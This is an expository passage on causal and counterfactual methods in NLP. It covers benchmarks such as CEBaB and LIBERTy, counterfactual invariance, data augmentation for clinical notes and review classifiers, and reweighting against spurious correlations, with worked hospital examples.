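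A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a second attempt may also differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) address this for text that a model wrote itself. They describe the choice of a word as adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. They infer random numbers that could have produced a finished sentence, then alter the model and reuse those numbers to see what it would have written. Other descriptions of the randomness fit the same word probabilities but give different counterfactuals, so the result depends on which description is assumed.

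### A benchmark with a known process

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Reichart but not Feder, question whether human rewrites are the right standard. Their benchmark, *LIBERTy*, consists of texts produced by a process they specified in full. It covers interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms and personal statements by job applicants.

For each text, a set of equations with random noise sets the value of each concept. In the job applications, for example, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through other concepts such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values, an outline taken from real writing and some invented personal details. To make the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept and recalculate everything that depends on it, using the same noise. GPT-4o then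 writes the text again from the new values and the same outline and details. It always picks the most likely next word, so the writing step adds no randomness.

Here the order of the methods reversed. Explanations from model-written edits had an average error of 0.55, while the best of the matching methods had 0.34. That method compares texts using an encoder trained on the same prediction task. It ranked pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the edits, which is about chance. LEACE, a newer relative of INLP, was tested only on the symptom texts, where its error was 0.65 and that of the edits was 0.67.

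Toker and colleagues conclude that CEBaB measures how well a method imitates human editing. T5's results support this, since it was the best editor on CEBaB and the one that had trained on the dataset's human edits. But LIBERTy may favour matching in a similar way. Its candidate texts come from the same equations and the same writer as the correct answers, while an editor has to guess how far a change of gender should alter someone's education, so part of the editor's error may come from not knowing the equations. Matching also has a smaller lead for GPT-4o, where its error was 0.48 and that of the edits was 0.58, than for DeBERTa, a small classifier trained on these texts, where matching had an error of 0.16.

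The benchmark can also test the models themselves, all of which date from before 2025. Changing an applicant's gender moved GPT-4o's prediction by 0.208 and the true rating by 0.369. Toker and colleagues attribute such low sensitivity to training meant to reduce bias. This explanation fits the nurse interviews less well, since race moved GPT-4o's predictions there by 0.724, more than for any other model and well above the true effect of 0.484.

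### Concepts or neurons

CEBaB and LIBERTy both start with concepts in the world and follow them through the text to the prediction. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), again including Reichart but not Feder, instead draw a graph of the concepts that a model finds in a text and uses to reach its answer. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, published in June, the model under study classifies a set of texts, proposes concepts that distinguish the classes and labels each text with them. It then rewrites the texts over 11 rounds, one concept at a time. The procedure keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. An algorithm that finds causal structure in data then draws the graph.

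The researchers had no correct graph to compare theirs with, so they tested whether a concept's direct causes in their graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. For gpt-oss-20b on the symptom texts, the direct causes of the diagnosis predicted it with 67% accuracy, against an average of 59% for the alternatives. For Qwen3-14B choosing the better of two answers to a question, the difference was smaller, at 64% against 62%. The test measures only correlation, and the researchers also acknowledge that the model's labels and its checks on its own rewrites may be wrong.

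They give a practical reason for working with concepts. They consider research on neurons and circuits, the small groups of components that carry out a task, valuable basic science, but they think it often fails to give people the explanations they need. For instance, a doctor using a diagnostic model wants to know whether the patient's cough affected the diagnosis, which is not clear from a list of neurons.

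Wu and colleagues had already taken an opposing position in 2022, that the ideal explanation shows what causal role a model's internal representations play in its behaviour. Their version with transplanted states suggests that an explanation can do this and still be expressed in terms of concepts. They gave it a review that complained about loud music and praised the waiters, and traced the prediction through the block for each concept. The trace through the noise block highlighted "loud", and the one through the service block highlighted "friendly" and "waiter" but also, wrongly, "delicious". An ordinary classifier showed no such separation. But training had put the concepts in those blocks, so the result does not show where the original classifier represents them.

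Research on models' internals also needs counterfactual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues used theirs to check common methods for altering a model's internals, and found that changes aimed at gender also affected unrelated sentences. The doctor can answer the question about the cough with a good rewrite and two runs of the model. But asking the same model again cannot establish whether the concepts it lists are the ones it computes with.

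## The 2022 survey and causal methods for robust prediction

Counterfactual texts can improve a classifier as well as explain it, because they can teach it which features of a text to ignore. Feder and twelve co-authors discuss this in the second half of their 2022 survey in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. That half is about using causal ideas to make language models more robust, fair and explainable. The first half is about using NLP to answer causal questions in fields such as medicine and social science.

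### Text as confounder, outcome or treatment

The survey returns to its example of an online forum, whose managers now want to reduce harassment and might ask whether having a female icon attracts it. The topic of a post is a possible confounder, since some topics draw more users with female icons and some draw more abuse. An analyst can use a program to extract the topic from the text and then adjust for it. But the program has to capture every confounding property of the text, and no test can show that it has.

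Text is the outcome if the managers ask whether suspending users for a week instead of a day makes them less abusive. Even if they assign suspensions at random, they still have to measure abuse. Suppose a clustering program sorts all the posts written after the suspensions into toxic and non-toxic groups. The boundary between the groups depends on every post, and therefore on every user's suspension. One user's measured outcome then depends on other users' treatments, which violates consistency. The survey recommends developing the measure on one sample and estimating the effect on another.

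Text is the treatment if the question is whether addressing readers as "you" gets a post reported as offensive. These posts may also be less polite, so the analyst has to separate the effect of "you" from the effect of politeness.

Feldman and colleagues face the same problem when they adjust a language model's internal features as it writes. They look for features whose activity differs between, say, civil and uncivil comments, and a researcher picks those that make sense as hypotheses. In one example, they increased the activity of a feature for insults as the model replied to a resident who wanted leaf blowers banned. The reply went from polite agreement to mockery, but it also stopped supporting the ban, so a reader might object to the insult or to the position.

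To control for such side effects, the researchers use each reply's vector with the treatment information removed. They predict each number in the vector from the treatment and keep only the remainder. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, controlling for the full vectors gave an average error of about 4. Removing the treatment information first reduced the average error to between 1.0 and 1.6, depending on the language model and the removal method.

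The simulations favour the method because the researchers generated the outcomes from vectors with the treatment already removed, so nothing discarded in the removal could affect the outcome. With real readers, the discarded information could matter, for example if insults nearly always came with a change of position.

*The Confounder Trap* (July 2026) also deals with representations that encode the treatment. It separates the effect of changing only the property that readers perceive from the effect of changing a text's label, which may involve other changes. The analysis assumes that the label matches what readers perceive. This assumption is reasonable if the treatment is the presence of certain words, but harder to defend for a property like civility.

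### A classifier that recognises the hospital

The survey's main example of poor robustness is a classifier that detects a diagnosis in patients' records. The records come from several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and how staff write. The classifier does worse at hospitals outside the training data, and inspection shows that it relies on irrelevant features such as formatting.

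As an invented example, suppose the training data contain notes for 100 patients at hospital A, which puts boilerplate text in every note, and 100 at hospital B, which never does. The condition affects 80 of the patients at A and 20 of those at B. A classifier that diagnoses the condition if and only if a note contains the boilerplate is right about the 80 ill patients at A and the 80 healthy ones at B, so its accuracy is 80%.

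If the classifier is then used at a hospital where half the patients have the condition, whether or not their notes contain boilerplate, its accuracy falls to 50%. At a hospital where every note contains boilerplate but only 20% of patients have the condition, its accuracy would be 20%.

A classifier that used the symptoms and was right about 75% of both ill and healthy patients would score 75% in all these places. But it would score lower than the other classifier on new notes from A and B, so anyone relying on the usual test on held-out data would choose the wrong classifier.

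The link between boilerplate and the condition is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The survey distinguishes such correlations from features that vary only in importance. For example, the word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but it expresses the reviewer's opinion in both cases.

### Counterfactual invariance

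Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined what it would mean for a classifier to ignore the hospital. Let X(z) be the note as it would have been if the patient had gone to hospital z with the same condition. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the hospital if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all hospitals z and z′

Nobody has both notes for the same patient, so nobody can check this directly. It does, however, have a consequence that ordinary data can reveal. In the example, the diagnosis Y and the hospital Z both shape the note X. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the note that the hospital doesn't influence. That part still differs between the hospitals on average, because A has more ill patients, but the diagnosis accounts for the whole difference. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the predictions must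 therefore have the same distribution at both hospitals:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

This means that f(X) is independent of Z given Y. The boilerplate classifier fails this test because it predicts the condition for everyone at A and no one at B, whether or not they are ill.

Comparing patients with the same diagnosis matters because a perfect classifier would find the condition in 80% of patients at A and 20% at B, and so would fail a rule that required equal rates overall. The overall rule, f(X) ⊥ Z, applies when a confounder links the label to Z and the text influences the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. If Z is a person's race or sex, fairness researchers call the overall rule demographic parity, and they call the conditional rule, which compares people with the same label, equalised odds. Veitch and colleagues show that the causal graph determines which rule follows from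 invariance.

A classifier can pass the test without being invariant, because the test compares groups of notes and invariance is defined for individual notes. Suppose the day shift writes half of the notes at each hospital, whatever the diagnosis. A classifier that predicts the condition for day notes at A and night notes at B would then predict it for half the ill patients and half the healthy ones at both hospitals, so it would pass. But giving any note the other hospital's style would reverse the prediction. Data from A and B also can't show how a classifier would react to the formatting at a third hospital.

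### Changing the data or constraining the learner

One remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds counterfactual texts to the training data. In the example, every note would get a second version in the other hospital's style, with the same diagnosis. Each of the 100 ill and 100 healthy patients would then have one note with boilerplate and one without. The boilerplate classifier would get only 50% of these 400 notes right, so relying on boilerplate would not help the learner.

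This requires good rewrites, and it isn't always clear what makes a rewrite good. The survey gives the example of turning American English into British English. An editor should obviously change "colors" to "colours", but whether to change "congress" to "parliament" depends on whether the country is supposed to influence the text's topic or only its spelling. Rewriting can also create new shortcuts. Editors who have to avoid negation, for instance, may all use the same substitute.

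The alternative to data augmentation is to constrain the classifier during training. A researcher can add a penalty for violating f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which requires knowing the hospital for every note, or require the classifier to behave consistently across several environments, such as datasets from different hospitals. Neither method requires counterfactual notes. But a classifier can satisfy the constraint without being invariant, and according to the survey, separating causes from spurious features may require very many environments. When the survey appeared, researchers had applied these constraints only to classification, whereas augmentation also works for tasks such as translation.

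The constraint also has to match the causal graph. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to create a known spurious feature. When they switched the feature in the test reviews, 1.4% of predictions changed with the correct penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best classifier trained with the wrong one. In another test, where the classifier had to recognise clothing reviews and ignore their sentiment, the wrong penalty made it more sensitive to sentiment than no penalty did.

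### Results on reviews and comments

CausaLM offers a third approach, a counterfactual representation with the misleading concept removed. The researchers trained classifiers on their aggressive datasets, in which concept and label were strongly linked, and then changed the data. Accuracy was higher with the counterfactual representation than with the ordinary one: 0.742 versus 0.584 for topics, 0.971 versus 0.924 for gender, and 0.793 versus 0.75 for adjectives. Removing a concept also discards any legitimate information it provides about the label, so the method should help only when the misleading link does more harm than that loss.

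*DoCoGen* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2022), which Feder co-wrote, used data augmentation to adapt a classifier from one kind of review to another. The program hides words typical of the original domain, such as "knife" in a review of kitchenware, and a language model fills the gaps with words suited to another domain, such as electronics. The model learns to do this from unlabelled reviews, so nobody has to write example pairs.

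The researchers gave the sentiment classifier only 100 labelled reviews from one domain, plus up to 16 rewrites of each. When the program had access to unlabelled reviews from the new domain, average accuracy there rose from 78.8% to 81.8%. When it didn't, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.8%. Some of the second gain came from more varied text, since hiding and refilling random words raised accuracy to 81.5%. A method that used gradient reversal, as CausaLM does, to hide the domain from the classifier reached 79.9% in the first case and 80.2% in the second.

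Human judges found the intended sentiment in 80% of a sample of 60 rewrites, compared with 88% for the original reviews. The benefit disappeared once the ordinary classifier had enough labelled data to exceed about 85% accuracy.

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), Wald, Feder and colleagues constrained the learner to be calibrated in every training environment. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 90% of the patients it gives a 0.9 probability of illness are ill. If the true figure is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another, the features behind that 0.9 relate to illness differently at the two hospitals, and the classifier may be relying on a spurious correlation. The researchers proved that a linear classifier that is calibrated in every training environment ignores spurious features. The proof assumes that the features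 are normally distributed and that there are more than twice as many sufficiently varied environments as spurious features.

The hospital example shows why two environments can be too few. A boilerplate classifier that gives every patient at A a probability of 0.8 and every patient at B a probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated at both, although it fails the test of conditional independence. A third hospital with boilerplate and few ill patients would expose it. (The proof also assumes that the condition is equally common everywhere, which isn't true in this example.)

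One experiment used a dataset of online comments, where the task was to detect toxic comments and the environments were demographic groups. A penalty for poor calibration raised BERT's accuracy across groups from 63.7% to 80.4%. But recalibrating the finished classifier on all the groups pooled together gave 77.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on treating the groups separately. The test comments also came from groups already in the training data. The test closest to the survey's example used images of tissue from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. There the penalty raised tumour detection accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%, compared with 71.2% for pooled recalibration.

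### Notes in another caregiver's style

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, tried augmentation on real clinical notes. Hospitals tend to send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's style and not the illness. Ideally, it would train on the notes that every caregiver would have written about every patient, and minimise

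(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of patient notes, K is the number of caregivers, and yᵢ is the correct label for note i. The term x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of note i as caregiver c would have written it, h is the classifier, and ℓ measures the classifier's error.

Simply asking a language model to imitate a caregiver can introduce errors into a note. If a doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may treat high readings as part of the doctor's style and add one to a healthy patient's note. The researchers therefore use other data in the patient's record, such as medications and laboratory results, to find similar patients. They assume that these data account for everything that affects both which caregiver writes the note and what it contains.

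For the clinical tasks, they estimated the vector of the missing note with difference-in-differences, a method economists use to study the effects of policies. Caregivers write progress notes during a hospital stay and a discharge summary at the end. To estimate the summary that caregiver c would have written for a patient, they looked for a similar patient who had the same caregiver at first but whose summary was written by c. As an invented example with vectors of two numbers, suppose this second patient's progress note is (1, 1) and the summary is (3, 2), a difference of (2, 1). If the first patient's progress note is (2, 1), adding that difference gives an estimated summary of (4, 2). This assumes that the change from note to summary would have been the same for both patients.

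They trained a medical version of BERT to find mentions of medical conditions, using notes from one Boston hospital in the MIMIC-III collection, and tested it on records from three other institutions. Augmentation raised precision, the share of its findings that were correct, by more than 7 percentage points, and recall, the share of real mentions that it found, by more than 8. It clearly outperformed the alternatives, including several ways of constraining how the model learns. Adding notes that a language model wrote without matched patients helped slightly at the original hospital, but helped less than any other method at the other institutions.

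The paper also covers finding demographic information left in notes after names and dates are removed, and an altered version of the CEBaB restaurant reviews. In the altered reviews, mentioning the food had a correlation of 0.72 with a particular overall rating. The table gives F1 (which combines precision and recall) for the notes and accuracy for the reviews, both in per cent.

| Method | Notes, same hospital | Notes, elsewhere | Original CEBaB | Altered CEBaB |
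|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.3 | 66.9 | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 | 84 | 68 |
| Augmentation without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 | 80 | 62 |
| Causal augmentation | 79.7 | 71.9 | 84 | 75 |

Reweighting needs no new texts. It gives each example the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), so that rare combinations of label and spurious feature count for more. In the two-hospital example, each of the 20 ill patients at B would count 2.5 times and each of the 80 at A 0.625 times, so both groups would total 50. A drawback is that a few notes then have a large influence. On the demographic task, reweighting still achieved about three fifths of the gain from augmentation, at much lower cost.

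In simulations with 600 training examples and a strong spurious correlation, augmentation outperformed reweighting even when the counterfactuals made only about a fifth of the right change on average. With more data, reweighting did better than augmentation with these poor counterfactuals, because extra examples reduce random error but don't correct a systematic mistake in the rewriting.

The results on other hospitals' notes are the best evidence here that causal augmentation helps in practice, but they don't establish why it helps. The researchers varied the caregiver within one hospital, then tested at other hospitals, which differ in many ways besides their caregivers. The comparison on CEBaB is also uneven, because the causal method added 2,537 reviews and the unmatched method added 1,000.

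A sample rewrite in the paper's appendix shows that generated text can omit a diagnosis. GPT-4 invented a discharge summary for a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of high blood pressure, then rewrote it in a terser style. Feder and colleagues present this as a change in style, but the rewrite leaves out the high blood pressure. A classifier trained on the rewrite to detect that condition would learn from a wrong label. The main clinical results avoid this problem because they rely on estimated vectors.

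*Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a safeguard in which the prompt lists the terms that the language model must keep unchanged. The method also discards some rewrites that have lost important clinical terms. But its tests use other notes from MIMIC-III to predict outcomes such as death and readmission, so they provide little evidence of robustness at a new hospital.

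It is less clear whether augmentation would help a large language model that makes the predictions itself. In the 2023 paper, large models wrote text for much smaller classifiers. The researchers also tested GPT-3 as a classifier on the demographic task, without augmentation, and it did worse than the medical version of BERT. DoCoGen's benefit disappeared as the ordinary classifier improved, which suggests that stronger models have less to gain. But a model can score well on familiar data and still rely on the hospital's style. Someone who can't retrain a model can still test for this by rewriting a note in another style and checking whether the answer changes.

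### Causal models of text are partial

All these methods depend on a causal graph, and Feder and colleagues say in their survey that a complete graph generally can't be obtained for text. In their view, how to use partial graphs safely is a critical open question. Hidden confounders are probably everywhere in language, because a text expresses many connected ideas and the label concerns only some of them. Sometimes the analyst can't observe the variable that the classifier should ignore. For example, a researcher who wants a classifier to ignore dialect may know only where each writer lives.

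A missing variable can also make a classifier ignore too much. Suppose age helps predict the condition, and hospital A's patients are older than patients with the same diagnosis elsewhere. A classifier trained to satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y would then have to give up useful information about age along with the boilerplate.
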